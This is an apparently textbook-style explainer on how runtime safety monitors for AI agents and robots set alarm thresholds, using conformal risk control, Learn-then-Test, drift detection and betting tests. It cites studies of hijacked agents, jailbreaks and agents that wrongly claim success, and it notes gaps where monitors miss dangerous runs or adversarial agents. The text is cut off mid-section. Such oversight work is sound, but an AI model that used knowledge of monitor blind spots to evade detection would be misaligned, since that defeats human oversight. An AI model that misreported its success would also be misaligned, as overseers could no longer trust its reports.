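# Evaluating runtime safety monitors with fixed and adaptive detection thresholds

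## How a safety monitor turns a score into an alarm

A runtime safety monitor is a program that scores an AI system's behavior while the system runs and raises an alarm when a score is too high. Developers attach monitors to chatbots, to robot arms and to agents, which are AI models that carry out tasks by calling tools such as mail clients and web browsers. Training and pre-release testing cannot cover every situation a deployed system will meet, so a monitor gives the operator a chance to step in when a problem they missed occurs.

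Suppose a company lets an AI agent handle its invoices and its email with suppliers. After each task, a monitor reads the log and scores the run from 0 to 1, with a higher score meaning the run looks more dangerous. Runs that score above 0.8 go to a human reviewer, who checks whether the agent did something harmful, such as paying an account given in a forged email. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) also lists halting the output and calling in a stronger checking model as possible responses.

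A *case* is the unit that the monitor scores and somebody later judges safe or dangerous. In the company's example, it is one whole agent run. A score raises an alarm if it is above the *threshold*, q, which is 0.8 here. The *detection rate* is the share of dangerous cases that raise an alarm, the *false-alarm rate* is the share of safe cases that do, and the *alarm rate* is the share of all cases that do.

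Confusing the flag rate per call with the flag rate per episode can lead to large errors. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026), a paper on detecting the moment an agent gives in and leaks information, scores individual calls within an episode. With the threshold set at a nominal flag rate of 5% per call, 59% of episodes contain at least one flag. If flags were independent, the figure would be about 69%, but they cluster in the same episodes. The 5% rate is the relevant one if a flag only sends a single call to a reviewer, but the 59% rate matters if a flag stops the agent.

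A monitor can also score steps and still treat the whole run as the case. Schirmer and colleagues do this: the alarm sounds at the first step that crosses the threshold, and one such step in a safe sequence makes the whole sequence a false alarm. That amounts to comparing the highest step score in the run with q. (Their scores measure safety, so their alarm sounds when a score drops *below* the threshold. Flipping the sign gives the same rule.)

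### Why most alarms can be false

Say the company's agent completes 10,000 runs in a month and 20 of them are dangerous. The numbers in this table are invented.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous runs | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Safe runs | 100 | 9,880 | 9,980 |
| All runs | 116 | 9,884 | 10,000 |

The detection rate is 16/20, or 80%. The false-alarm rate is 100/9,980, or 1.0%, and the alarm rate is 1.16%. Although the detection rate is high and the false-alarm rate is low, about six in seven of the 116 logs the reviewer opens are false alarms. The *precision*, which is the share of alarms that fall on dangerous cases, is 16/116, or 14%.

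Precision depends on how common danger is. If π is the share of cases that are dangerous, D the detection rate and F the false-alarm rate, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi D}{\pi D + (1-\pi)F}.$$

On a benchmark of 5,000 dangerous and 5,000 safe runs, the same monitor, with the same D and F, raises 4,000 true alarms and about 50 false ones. Its precision rises to 99%, although the monitor itself has not improved.

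In their share of attacks, published test sets are much closer to that benchmark than to the company's month. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, audited eleven evaluations and found that attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the samples in test sets that also contained normal ones. Their own simple trained detector catches 77% of hijacked sessions and flags 19% of the rest. They calculated that if 2% of sessions were hijacked, an analyst would get about 203 alerts per 1,000 sessions, with 12.2 false alerts for every true one. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports precision of 0.97 to 0.99 on a pool in which 144 of 165 runs failed, and notes that no real deployment would match that proportion.

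The false-alarm rate also depends on which safe cases it is measured on, so it can change even when the monitor stays the same. The detector that Abbasi and colleagues tested flags 12% of ordinary benign runs but 39% of "hard negatives", harmless runs that are difficult to tell apart from attacks. At a 2% attack rate, changing only the mix of the two moves its precision between 0.117 and 0.039.

Sorting a queue full of false alarms can make it easier to manage. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026) ranks alarms for human review, leaves the monitor's original decisions in force, and warns that its ranking does not certify any run as safe.

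### Moving the threshold and improving the score

The company might decide that 100 false alarms a month is too many, or that four missed runs is. Either way it can move q. Here is the same invented month at three thresholds:

| Threshold q | Dangerous runs caught | Dangerous runs missed | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 19 | 1 | 500 | 4% |
| 0.8 | 16 | 4 | 100 | 14% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 33% |

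Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses, and lowering it does the reverse. Neither changes the order of the runs' scores. If a safe run scores 0.85 and a dangerous one scores 0.7, any single threshold that flags the dangerous run also flags the safe one. Flagging only the dangerous run requires a scoring method that ranks it higher.

The usual measure of ordering is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate as q falls from the top of the scale to the bottom. AUROC equals the probability that a randomly chosen dangerous case scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one, counting ties as half. A score that carries no information gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. Joining the three points in the table and the two corners of the plot with straight lines gives an AUROC of about 0.97. That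 is an excellent ranking, yet six in seven alarms are still false at q = 0.8. AUROC involves no threshold and does not depend on how rare danger is, so it is good for comparing scores but useless for planning reviewers' workload.

Changing the score while keeping the thresholding method shows how much a monitor depends on the score's ranking. Schirmer and colleagues monitored a small language model for wrong solutions to mathematics problems. One score came from a separate model trained to grade each step. The other was the solver's own confidence in its least certain token, which required no additional model. With the tolerated false-alarm rate near 30%, monitors using the grading model caught over 90% of wrong solutions, and those using the solver's confidence caught around half.

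No threshold helps if a detector's scores don't separate hijacked runs from benign ones. When Abbasi and colleagues trained the detector described above on one benchmark and ran it on another, its AUROC was 0.473, about chance. At its old threshold, it flagged 22.4% of benign runs and 22.5% of hijacked ones. An operator could choose a new threshold to get any number of alerts, but those alerts would be no better than a random sample of the traffic.

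### Fitting, calibrating and testing

To build a monitor, a developer divides recorded cases into three groups. The developer *fits* the score by training the scoring model on the first group, and chooses the threshold using the second, the *calibration set*. The developer measures the reported rates on the third, the *held-out test set*, which is not used for fitting or choosing the threshold.

The data used to train the monitor, choose its threshold and test it should be kept separate. A trained model tends to perform better on its training cases than on new ones, so the safe runs among them get unusually low scores. A threshold chosen from those scores will be too low, and new safe runs will cross it more often than the developer planned. Choosing the threshold on the test set is the same mistake, since the threshold that performs best there does so partly by chance.

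*CURA* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) monitors an agent that operates a desktop computer and treats each whole run as one case. Of 361 runs, 290 succeeded and 71 failed. The study divides the successes into three disjoint groups, trains the monitor's learned parts on one, chooses the threshold on another and measures false alarms on the last, then repeats the whole procedure 200 times with fresh splits. Successes are enough for this purpose because a false-alarm rate concerns only the good cases, where "good" means the task got done. The failures it aims to catch come from an agent that is not trying to evade the monitor, so its detection rates are little evidence of how well it would catch an agent that is. Many monitors in this literature, including those for robots, have the same limitation.

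Even with separate splits, applying test results to deployment requires an assumption, usually *exchangeability*, which means that reordering the calibration and deployment cases would not change their joint probability. Cards dealt from a well-shuffled deck are exchangeable, and so are runs of an unchanged agent on an unchanged stream of tasks, if nothing about a run depends on when it happened. Suppose a calibration set contains 99 safe runs. Under exchangeability, a new safe run is as likely as each of those 99 to have the highest score, so, ignoring ties, its chance of scoring above all of them is 1 in 100. If the company upgrades its agent in March, runs from February and April are no longer exchangeable, and the 1 in 100 chance is no longer guaranteed.

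### Four ways to handle the threshold

The simplest design is a single fixed threshold. The company picks 0.8 before launch and applies it to every run. Schirmer and colleagues use this design, with the same threshold at every step of every sequence.

A threshold can also vary by step on a schedule that the developer sets in advance. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) monitors robots, whose risk scores can rise and fall during a successful job as the arm reaches, grasps and places. A single cutoff would be too crude for this, so *ReAP* computes a curve of thresholds from held-out successful runs. Setting a threshold for "halfway through the job" requires a job length, which isn't known in advance, so *ReAP* uses the average length of the successful calibration runs and holds the last threshold if the robot takes longer. *Foresight* (2026), another robot monitor, also computes its moving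 threshold solely from a dedicated calibration split. Because nothing that happens in deployment changes these schedules, they count as fixed thresholds for testing.

A threshold that varies over a run can be set separately at each time point or as a whole curve. Liu and colleagues compare the two methods, setting the whole curve from each successful run's largest standardized deviation from the average path. Setting each point separately does not directly control false alarms over a run, because a safe run has many chances to cross the threshold. In one of their simulated settings, the separate method gave warnings an average of 15% of the way through failed runs, compared with 45% for the whole-curve method, counting a missed failure as 100%. But its balanced accuracy, the average of the detection rate and the share of successful runs that raise no alarm, was lower, at 0.618 compared with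 0.744.

An operator can also reset the threshold from time to time and keep it fixed in between. When Kumar and colleagues applied their monitor to runs in which a stronger model did the planning, the ranking got worse, with an AUROC of 0.717, and the false-alarm rate tripled. They advise recalibrating for each such regime on successful runs from that regime. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* scores a changed agent twice, once against the original trusted runs and once against a reference recalibrated on the changed runs. A monitor that is recalibrated periodically is adaptive over its whole life, because data from deployment determine each new threshold, but it is fixed between recalibrations, so each of those periods can have its own held-out test.

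Finally, an update rule can move the threshold after every case. *The Price of Self-Calibration* (2026) analyses a version in which each alarm raises the threshold a little and each case without an alarm lowers it by less, with no human involved. A run that scores 0.82 on Monday may therefore raise an alarm while a run that scores 0.86 on Thursday does not, because the threshold has risen in the meantime. The update doesn't change the scores or their AUROC, but the runs that raise alarms in a given month are no longer necessarily the ones with the highest scores.

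A monitor can also relearn its score while adjusting its threshold. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026) describes a robot monitor that refits the last layer of its scoring model after each episode, using the outcomes so far. It adjusts its threshold separately, and only after successful episodes. Refitting can change how episodes rank against each other, while adjusting the threshold can only change how many of them raise an alarm. If an evaluation uses both and reports a single improved result, readers cannot tell which one caused the improvement.

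These distinctions matter because different designs can lead to different conclusions from the same data. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) compares a frozen threshold with a continually adjusted one on identical scores. The task is to answer questions with ten options. The threshold decides which options stay in the answer set, and a miss is a set without the right answer. The target miss rate was 10%. After a harmful shift to computer-science questions, the frozen threshold missed 23.6% of the time and the adjusted one 10.2%. The adjusted threshold stayed much closer to the target, but the frozen threshold's rising miss rate showed that the questions had changed, while the adjusted threshold's steady rate did not.

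If the company fixes the threshold q at 0.8 and measures 1% false alarms on held-out runs, that result applies to a threshold of 0.8. But if q changes after every run, it may have a different value within a week, so a claim of 1% false alarms has to be about the rule that updates q.

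## What a held-out test shows about a fixed threshold

For a fixed threshold, calibration and the held-out test each produce a false-alarm rate, and the two rates support different claims.

Suppose the invoice company has 99 agent runs that its reviewers have judged safe, and it wants at most 5% of safe runs to raise an alarm. It needs no dangerous runs to choose q. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) describes the same method for detecting outliers, which scores a clean data set, takes a high quantile of those scores as the threshold, and flags any new case that scores above it.

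### Choosing q from 99 safe runs

The usual rule is *conformal risk control*. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, give it for error measures in general. For false alarms it becomes

$$\hat q = \inf\left\{\,q : \frac{n}{n+1}\,\hat F(q) + \frac{1}{n+1} \le \alpha \right\},$$

where n is the number of safe calibration cases, F̂(q) is the share of them that score above q, and "inf" picks out the lowest q that meets the condition. The lowest is the one to want, since lower thresholds catch more. If k of the n cases score above q, the condition reduces to (k + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α. With n = 99 and α = 0.05, k + 1 can be at most 5, so at most four of the 99 safe runs may raise an alarm.

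Suppose the five highest scores among the company's safe runs are 0.87, 0.74, 0.69, 0.64 and 0.60. The rule sets q at 0.60, which leaves four runs above it.

If the next safe run is exchangeable with the 99 calibration runs, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when they are all ranked by score. It raises an alarm only if it ranks in the top five. Ignoring ties, the probability of this is exactly 5%, regardless of how good the scores are or how they are distributed.

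The extra 1/(n + 1) in the rule counts the next case, whose score is still unknown, as a false alarm. With 100 safe runs and a 5% target, a developer who left this term out would allow five alarms. The next safe run would then raise an alarm with probability 6/101, or 5.9%.

Angelopoulos and colleagues prove the result for any bounded error that never increases as the threshold becomes more conservative. False alarms meet that condition because raising q can only remove alarms, but the share of alarms that are false can go up or down as q rises. In their 2022 paper, they construct cases where the rule misses its target for such an error by almost the largest amount possible. A company that wants at most half of its alarms to be false therefore can't use the formula with that target.

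### How far the true rate can lie from 5%

The 5% false-alarm rate is an average over both the calibration data and the next case, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains. This is the *in-expectation guarantee*. But the company draws one calibration set and may keep the resulting threshold for months. The true false-alarm rate for that threshold is a single unknown number, which can be above or below 5%.

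When scores are independent and have no ties, the true rate follows a Beta distribution exactly across possible calibration sets. *A Gentle Introduction* gives the formula, which here yields Beta(5, 95), with a mean of 5% and a standard deviation of 2.2 percentage points. Ninety percent of calibration sets give a true rate between 2.0% and 9.0%. About 44% give a rate above the 5% that the company asked for, and one in forty gives a rate above 10%.

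A company with 9,980 safe runs a month would get about 200 false alarms at a 2% false alarm rate and about 900 at 9%. A correct calibration procedure can produce either rate.

Angelopoulos and colleagues report the same kind of spread in an image task, where the error was the share of tumor pixels missed. They used 1,000 calibration images, a target of 10%, and 1,000 random splits of the data. The average error was 9.87%, very near the target, but the standard deviation from split to split was 1.14 points. (Some of that comes from the limited number of test images.)

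More calibration cases narrow the spread. With 999 safe runs instead of 99, 90% of calibration sets would give the company a true rate between 3.9% and 6.2%. *A Gentle Introduction* suggests that about 1,000 calibration cases are enough for most purposes.

### A bound for nearly every calibration set

An operator who can't live with a 44% chance of overshooting needs a *high-probability guarantee*:

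$$\Pr\big(F(\hat q) \le \alpha\big) \ge 1-\delta.$$

F(q̂) is the true false-alarm rate at the chosen threshold, and the probability is taken over calibration sets. With δ = 0.05, at most one calibration set in twenty may produce a threshold with a true rate above α.

*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) describes one way to choose the threshold. The developer lists candidate thresholds before looking at the calibration scores, then tests them from highest to lowest. For each candidate, the developer tries to reject the hypothesis that the true false-alarm rate is above 5%. If k of the 99 safe runs raise an alarm, the exact binomial p-value is the probability of k or fewer alarms in 99 independent runs if the true rate were 5%. The developer stops at the first candidate whose p-value exceeds δ and deploys the last one that passed.

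Testing many thresholds this way needs no correction for multiple tests. The procedure can go wrong only if it passes the first threshold on the list whose true rate is above 5%, and the chance of that is at most 5%. A Bonferroni correction, which divides δ by the number of candidates, is much stricter. With only ten candidates, it would require a p-value of at most 0.005, so even a threshold with zero alarms in 99 runs would fail, because its p-value is 0.006.

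The table shows this calculation for 99 safe runs, assuming in each row that q equals the (k+1)th highest safe score, so that k runs score above it.

| Alarms among the 99 (k) | Average true false-alarm rate | Chance that the true rate exceeds 5% | 95% upper bound on the true rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.6% | 3.0% |
| 1 | 2% | 3.9% | 4.7% |
| 2 | 3% | 12.2% | 6.2% |
| 3 | 4% | 26.5% | 7.6% |
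| 4 | 5% | 44.5% | 9.0% |

The third column is also the binomial p-value. It is at or below δ = 0.05 only in the rows with zero or one alarm, so the company may allow at most one alarm, compared with four under conformal risk control.

A second method, *upper-confidence-bound calibration*, uses the last column and gives the same threshold. The developer computes an upper bound on the true rate at every threshold and picks the lowest threshold whose bound is within the target. The bound is within the target with one alarm (4.7%) but not with two (6.2%).

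The choice of bound matters with so few cases. Schirmer and colleagues use a Hoeffding–Bentkus bound, which is valid for any error between 0 and 1 but is therefore looser than the exact binomial bound for yes-or-no alarms. With one alarm in the company's 99 runs, the Hoeffding–Bentkus p-value is about 0.088, which is too high, so the company could not allow any alarms.

The stricter guarantee raises q, so the monitor catches fewer dangerous runs. With the scores above, the company's threshold moves from 0.60 to 0.74, and the monitor now misses every dangerous run that scores between the two. In the invented month from earlier, a threshold of 0.6 caught 19 of 20 dangerous runs and a threshold of 0.8 caught 16, so the company would miss up to three more. False alarms also fall, to an average of 2% of safe runs, though the company was willing to tolerate 5%. That margin lets the company be fairly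 sure that this particular threshold stays within the 5% limit.

The gap between the alarm rates the two methods allow narrows as the calibration set grows. For a 5% target and 999 safe runs, conformal risk control allows 49 alarms and the exact binomial test at δ = 0.05 allows 38. Each method also needs a minimum number of safe runs, below which no threshold qualifies. For a 5% target, conformal risk control needs at least 19 and the binomial test needs 59. For a 1% target, the minimums are 99 and 299. At these minimum sizes, neither method allows any alarms in the calibration set.

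### What the held-out runs add

A held-out test measures the performance of the particular threshold the operator will use, whereas a calibration guarantee applies to the procedure that produced it.

Suppose the company freezes q at 0.60 and scores 300 more safe runs, of which 12 raise an alarm. The measured false-alarm rate is 4.0%, with a 95% Wilson interval from 2.3% to 6.9%. Calibration alone left anything from 2% to 9% quite plausible, so the test has narrowed the range. Like the calibration, the interval assumes that future runs are exchangeable with recorded ones.

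It also relies on the company keeping q fixed. If the company adjusted q after seeing the result, the 300 runs would become calibration data, and a new claim would need new runs or a bound that accounts for the search over values of q.

Researchers often instead split one data set at random many times, recalibrate the threshold on each split, and average the held-out rates. *A Gentle Introduction* recommends this as a check that the code is correct. The average should be close to the target, and a gap larger than sampling noise points to a bug. This is a good check of the procedure, but it doesn't measure how the deployed threshold performs, because each split has its own threshold.

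Neither kind of test ensures that the false-alarm rate is the same for every type of safe case. *A Gentle Introduction* gives the example of a method that is always right about 90% of a population and always wrong about a group that makes up the other 10%. The method is still right 90% of the time. In the company's case, a 5% rate overall could mean no false alarms on invoices and many on some rare kind of supplier dispute. Calibrating each type separately fixes that, if each type has enough safe runs. Thirteen runs are too few for a 5% target under either rule.

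### A rate per step and a rate per run

So far the whole run has been the case. If the company had calibrated on single steps, so that 5% of safe *steps* score above q, it would have a much weaker guarantee than it might think. For a safe run of T steps, each with false-alarm probability f, independence between steps would give

$$\Pr(\text{at least one alarm}) = 1-(1-f)^T.$$

If steps are independent and each has an alarm rate of f = 0.05, at least one alarm occurs in 40% of 10-step runs, 64% of 20-step runs and over 99% of 100-step runs. The real figures are usually lower because alarms cluster within a run, as they did in *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second*. Without any assumption about how steps depend on each other, the share of runs of T steps with at least one alarm can be as high as T times f, or 100% if that is smaller.

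Dividing the 5% false-alarm target by the number of steps would keep the false-alarm rate per run within the target. For runs of 20 steps, though, this allows only 0.25% per step, which lowers detection more than necessary when alarms cluster. It is better to calibrate the threshold on the highest step score from each of the 99 runs. These scores already reflect any dependence between steps, and the 5% target then applies to whole runs.

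Counting steps as cases also overstates the amount of data. Ninety-nine runs of 20 steps contain 1,980 steps, but the steps of one run share a task, a plan and often a mistake. A binomial bound that treats them as 1,980 independent cases will be far too tight.

A per-run guarantee still averages over short and long runs. A long safe run has more chances to cross a single threshold, so long runs will tend to account for more than their share of the false alarms.

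### Four monitors on the same language-model outputs

Schirmer and colleagues tested both kinds of guarantee on whole sequences. Their first task was to catch wrong solutions to problems from MATH, a standard set of mathematics questions. They monitored Claude Haiku 4.5, which solved 90% of the problems, and Mistral-7B-Instruct, which solved 26%. A third model labelled each solution by comparing its final answer with the reference solution, and the step-grading model described earlier supplied the scores.

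Two other data sets concerned harmful text. Anthropic's Red Teaming data consist of multi-turn conversations in which people tried to make a model misbehave, each rated for whether the attempt succeeded. Llama Guard, a general-purpose safety classifier, provided the scores for these conversations. FineHarm contains single exchanges. A small model trained on FineHarm's training portion scored them token by token.

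On each task, four monitors received the same scores and calibration data. Two used a single threshold, one set by conformal risk control and the other by an upper confidence bound. The other two came from *E-valuator* (2025), which treats monitoring as a statistical test that continues as the output unfolds. After each step, an e-valuator estimates how many times more probable the scores so far would be in a bad sequence than in a good one, and uses this ratio as evidence that the sequence is bad.

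The two e-valuators differ in how their cutoffs are set. The "anytime" version raises an alarm once the ratio reaches 1/α, which is 20 for a 5% target. If the ratio were exactly right, then by Ville's inequality the chance of a good sequence *ever* reaching that cutoff would be at most α, however long the sequence. The "PAC" ("probably approximately correct") version has a cutoff with a high-probability guarantee, based on the highest ratio reached by each sequence in a further set of good calibration sequences.

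Three of the four monitors stayed within their false-alarm bounds in every case. The fourth, e-valuator-anytime, exceeded its bound on Mistral's solutions at targets of 5% and 10%, probably because the theorem requires the true ratio and the monitor uses only an estimate. A separate classifier for each step learns this estimate from calibration data. *E-valuator* introduces the PAC version to control false alarms when the ratios are estimates.

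The result is reassuring about the simple thresholds, but ten runs per setting are too few to check a high-probability guarantee closely. If δ were 10%, a valid method could be expected to overshoot in one run out of ten, and it would be hard to distinguish from a method that overshoots twice as often as it should.

As in the 99-run example, the threshold from conformal risk control caught more wrong solutions on the mathematics problems than the more cautious one from the upper confidence bound. E-valuator-anytime caught the most at small targets, but this counts for less because it exceeded its false-alarm bound there.

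On the harmful-text data, E-valuator-PAC had the highest detection rate on the Red Teaming conversations, and the two single thresholds had the highest on FineHarm. Detection rates differed more between data sets than between monitors. They were close to 100% on FineHarm, whose scoring model was trained for that task, but below 80% on Red Teaming, where Llama Guard provided the scores. All the monitors met their false-alarm bounds on both data sets despite this difference, so meeting the bound did not indicate how much harm a monitor would detect.

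The single thresholds were also faster. On the mathematics problems, they flagged wrong solutions after about half the steps, while the e-valuators flagged them considerably later. However, Schirmer and colleagues average the delay only over the bad sequences that a monitor caught, so a monitor that catches only the obvious cases can look fast. Liu and colleagues avoid this problem in their robot study by counting a missed failure as a delay of 100%.

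### CURA's certified thresholds

Kumar and colleagues applied the high-probability method to computer-use agents in CURA. At each step, their monitor combines six signals, among them the number of tokens the agent has produced, how unfamiliar the screen looks, and phrases such as "different approach" in the agent's reasoning. The combined signal S feeds a running total:

$$W_t = \max(0,\; W_{t-1} + S_t - 0.5).$$

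The effect of a few odd steps on W fades, but the effect of a long series of them accumulates. The monitor raises an alarm when W reaches the threshold, so a run's score is its highest value of W, and the false-alarm rate is measured per run. The thresholds were chosen by Learn-then-Test, using exact binomial tests with δ = 0.05.

In this table, *recall* is the detection rate, the share of the 71 failed runs that raised an alarm. The last two columns are averages over the 200 three-way splits described earlier, where each split has its own threshold.

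| Target α | Threshold | False-alarm rate | Recall | Median steps of warning | Held-out false-alarm rate | Held-out recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 42.70 | 2.4% | 28.2% | 42 | 1.9% | 24% |
| 10% | 16.97 | 6.6% | 42.3% | 31 | 5.6% | 41% |
| 20% | 5.47 | 15.9% | 60.6% | 19 | 14.0% | 56% |

Kumar and colleagues use the third column for their main results and call the 6.6% a "realized" false-alarm rate in the abstract. According to the supplement, they computed those rates on the same successful runs they had used to choose the thresholds. The rates had to come out below their targets because the method discards any threshold at which they don't.

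The three rates correspond to 7, 19 and 46 alarms among the 290 successes. At δ = 0.05, an exact binomial test on 290 runs allows at most 8, 20 and 46. The selection rule therefore almost entirely determines the "realized" rates, which would have looked much the same for any monitor calibrated this way. A rate of 6.6% against a target of 10% is thus not separate evidence that the guarantee holds, though this doesn't undermine the guarantee itself, which rests on the binomial test.

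The held-out columns provide such evidence. Averaged over the splits, the false-alarm rate on unseen successful runs was below every target. The held-out rate exceeded its target in 2.0%, 4.5% and 6.5% of splits for the three targets respectively, compared with a permitted 5%. The 6.5% is not concerning, because a rate measured on a limited number of test runs will sometimes be above the target even when the true rate is below it, and the 200 splits are all reshuffles of the same 290 runs.

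Held-out recall was one to five points lower, probably in part because each split leaves fewer runs for calibration, so the same guarantee requires a stricter threshold.

The overall rate also hides variation between types of task. At the 10% threshold, the monitor raised an alarm on none of the 20 successful image-editing runs and on 7 (10.8%) of the 65 successful runs that involved several applications. With 65 runs, the excess over 10% could easily be chance. Even a true rate of 10.8% for that group would be consistent with the guarantee, which applies to all successful runs taken together.

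Kumar and colleagues state that their certificate covers only false alarms. It doesn't show how many failures an alarm catches, which varied widely in their own comparisons. They calibrated two crude alarms by the same method: one keeps a running count of tokens, and the other goes off when a run reaches a certain number of steps. On the calibration runs at the 10% target, CURA and both crude alarms had false-alarm rates just under 7%, and all three carried the same guarantee. CURA caught 30 of the 71 failures, and each crude alarm caught 24. At the 20% target, CURA caught 43, the token alarm 27 and the step counter 33. An alarm that went off at random on 5% of runs could also be certified, given enough calibration runs.

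### Why detection rates carry no such guarantee

In principle, the mathematics also works for missed detections. A developer can collect dangerous cases, count each miss as an error, and choose the highest threshold that keeps the miss rate within a target. Schirmer and colleagues did this on the mathematics problems, and the miss rates stayed within their targets, but the false-alarm rate was high whenever the target miss rate was low.

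One obstacle is that the invoice company has only 20 dangerous runs from its month of data. To keep the expected miss rate at or below 5%, conformal risk control requires (k + 1)/21 ≤ 0.05, where k is now the number of missed runs, so k must be zero. One of the 20 runs scored below 0.6, so the threshold would have to be lower than that run's score, and the company would face more than 500 false alarms a month.

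The small number of failures also makes the measured detection rate imprecise. At the 10% target, CURA caught 30 of 71 failures, a recall of 42.3%. The data are compatible with a true recall anywhere from 31% to 54% (95% Wilson interval). The false-alarm rate at the same threshold is based on 290 runs, about four times as many.

The interval holds only if future failures are like the 71 in the study. CURA's recall depends heavily on the type of failure. It caught 17 of 28 failures on tasks involving several applications, where the agent tends to struggle visibly for a long time. It caught 2 of 9 in the web browser and none of the 5 in the document editor and media player, where the agent typically finished quickly and wrongly claimed success. With the same monitor and threshold, recall was 42% across all tasks, 61% on multi-application tasks alone, and 30% (13 of 43) on the rest.

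Safe cases raise this problem too, but an operator can sample plenty of them from the system's own ordinary traffic. Most dangerous cases are ones that somebody staged or found after the fact. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (Chen, Kur and colleagues, 2026) lists several ways labelled unsafe data can go out of date: new jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training), previously unlabelled kinds of harm, and inputs from unfamiliar domains. Collecting more of this year's attacks would not make them exchangeable with attacks invented next year.

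Chen and colleagues train detectors on safe data alone and flag whatever looks unusual, so building the score doesn't depend on known attacks. However, these detectors rank unsafe cases above safe ones somewhat less reliably. Across six models, one of them reached AUROCs from 0.76 to 0.94, while a simple classifier trained with labelled unsafe examples reached 0.97 to 0.99. Measuring a detector's catch rate still requires a set of dangerous cases, and the result applies only to that set.

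## When a fixed threshold's calibration stops being valid

Suppose the company upgrades its agent in March, and the new version retries failed steps more often and writes longer logs. The threshold is still 0.60 and the test report still gives a false-alarm rate of 4.0%, but that rate was measured on the old version. The new runs aren't exchangeable with the 99 calibration runs, so the true rate might now be 1% or 20%.

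A monitor's output doesn't show when its threshold's calibration has stopped being valid. The monitor produces scores and alarms, and computing a false-alarm rate or a detection rate from them requires judging which runs were safe. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, points out that a classifier's accuracy can fall from 95% to 80% with no error signal until labels arrive, and that in production labels typically don't arrive in real time.

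Reviewers open every alarm, so they will see a jump in false alarms, but they never see the dangerous runs the monitor misses. In the invented month with q at 0.8, the monitor raised 116 alarms, 16 of them on dangerous runs. If it had caught only 4 dangerous runs, it would have raised 104. Chance alone typically moves a monthly count of that size by about 11, so the company could lose three quarters of its detections in a month that looks ordinary. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (Sandoval and Topcu, 2026) makes the same point about classifiers that block harmful text, where harmful text that gets through is counted as passed traffic, so the block rate doesn't change.

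### Three kinds of change

Safe runs may start to score higher, for example because longer logs raise the score. If every safe run in the invented month scored 0.1 higher, the company could return to 100 false alarms by raising q from 0.8 to 0.9. This would also restore the old detection rate if the dangerous runs' scores had risen by 0.1 too, but if those scores hadn't changed, the new threshold would catch 10 of the 20 dangerous runs instead of 16.

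Dangerous runs may instead start to score lower, perhaps because attackers have learned to write forged emails that resemble real ones. If they all scored 0.2 lower, the company would have to lower q to 0.6 to keep catching 16 of them, and it would get 500 false alarms a month instead of 100. Moving the threshold eases both problems, but it can't remove the extra overlap between safe and dangerous scores.

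When the score stops ranking dangerous runs above safe ones, changing q doesn't help. This happened when Abbasi and colleagues moved a detector to a new benchmark, and it can also happen when a robot monitor is kept frozen while the robot switches tasks.

Attacks can also become more common while the score distributions for attack and benign runs stay the same. This changes the precision and the alarm rate but not the false-alarm or detection rates, so the calibration is still valid. A method that uses only unlabelled scores will have trouble distinguishing this from the other changes.

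### Comparing recent scores with a frozen reference

A *drift detector* compares recent scores with a reference set of scores from before the change. The one Leong tested most thoroughly keeps a sliding window of the latest w scores and computes the *Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic*,

$$D = \sup_x \left|\hat F_w(x) - \hat F_{\text{ref}}(x)\right|,$$

where the two terms are the shares of window scores and of reference scores at or below x. D is the largest gap between them at any x. Suppose 10% of the company's reference runs scored above 0.5 and 35% of its last 100 runs did. The gap at 0.5 is 0.25, so D is at least 0.25. The detector raises a *drift alarm* when D exceeds a cutoff. A drift alarm concerns the scores as a whole and doesn't accuse any particular run.

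The reference has to stay frozen. If it included new scores as they came in, a slow enough change would shift the reference along with the window, and D would stay small.

Each time D is compared with the cutoff, it may exceed it by chance, so the probability of at least one false drift alarm grows with the number of tests, just as it does with the number of steps in a run. If each test has a 5% false-alarm probability and the tests are independent, a company that tests weekly has a 51% chance of a false drift alarm within 14 weeks and a 93% chance within a year. Overlapping windows make the tests dependent, which slows the growth but doesn't stop it.

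Leong accounted for repeated checks by calibrating on whole streams. He ran the detector on 50 streams of harmless prompts, recorded the largest D in each, and set the cutoff at the 97th percentile of those maxima. This correction works only for streams about as long as the ones he used. The cutoff is also noisy because the two highest of the 50 maxima largely determine it.

### Betting against "nothing has changed"

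A *betting test* controls false drift alarms over a stream of any length. Imagine a gambler who starts with one unit of money and bets before each run that it will score above 0.5. After run t the gambler's wealth is

$$W_t = W_{t-1}\big(1+\lambda\,(T_t-\mu_0)\big).$$

T is 1 if the run scores above 0.5 and 0 if it doesn't, and μ₀ is the old share of runs that score above 0.5 (0.1 here). λ is the size of the bet, which the gambler must choose before seeing the run. With λ = 2, a run above 0.5 multiplies the wealth by 2.8 and any other run multiplies it by 0.8. While the share stays at 10%, the expected multiplier is 0.1 × 2.8 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1, so the game is fair.

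*Ville's inequality* limits how lucky the gambler can get. For wealth that starts at 1, never goes negative and isn't expected to grow,

$$\Pr\big(W_t \ge 1/\delta \text{ for some } t\big) \le \delta.$$

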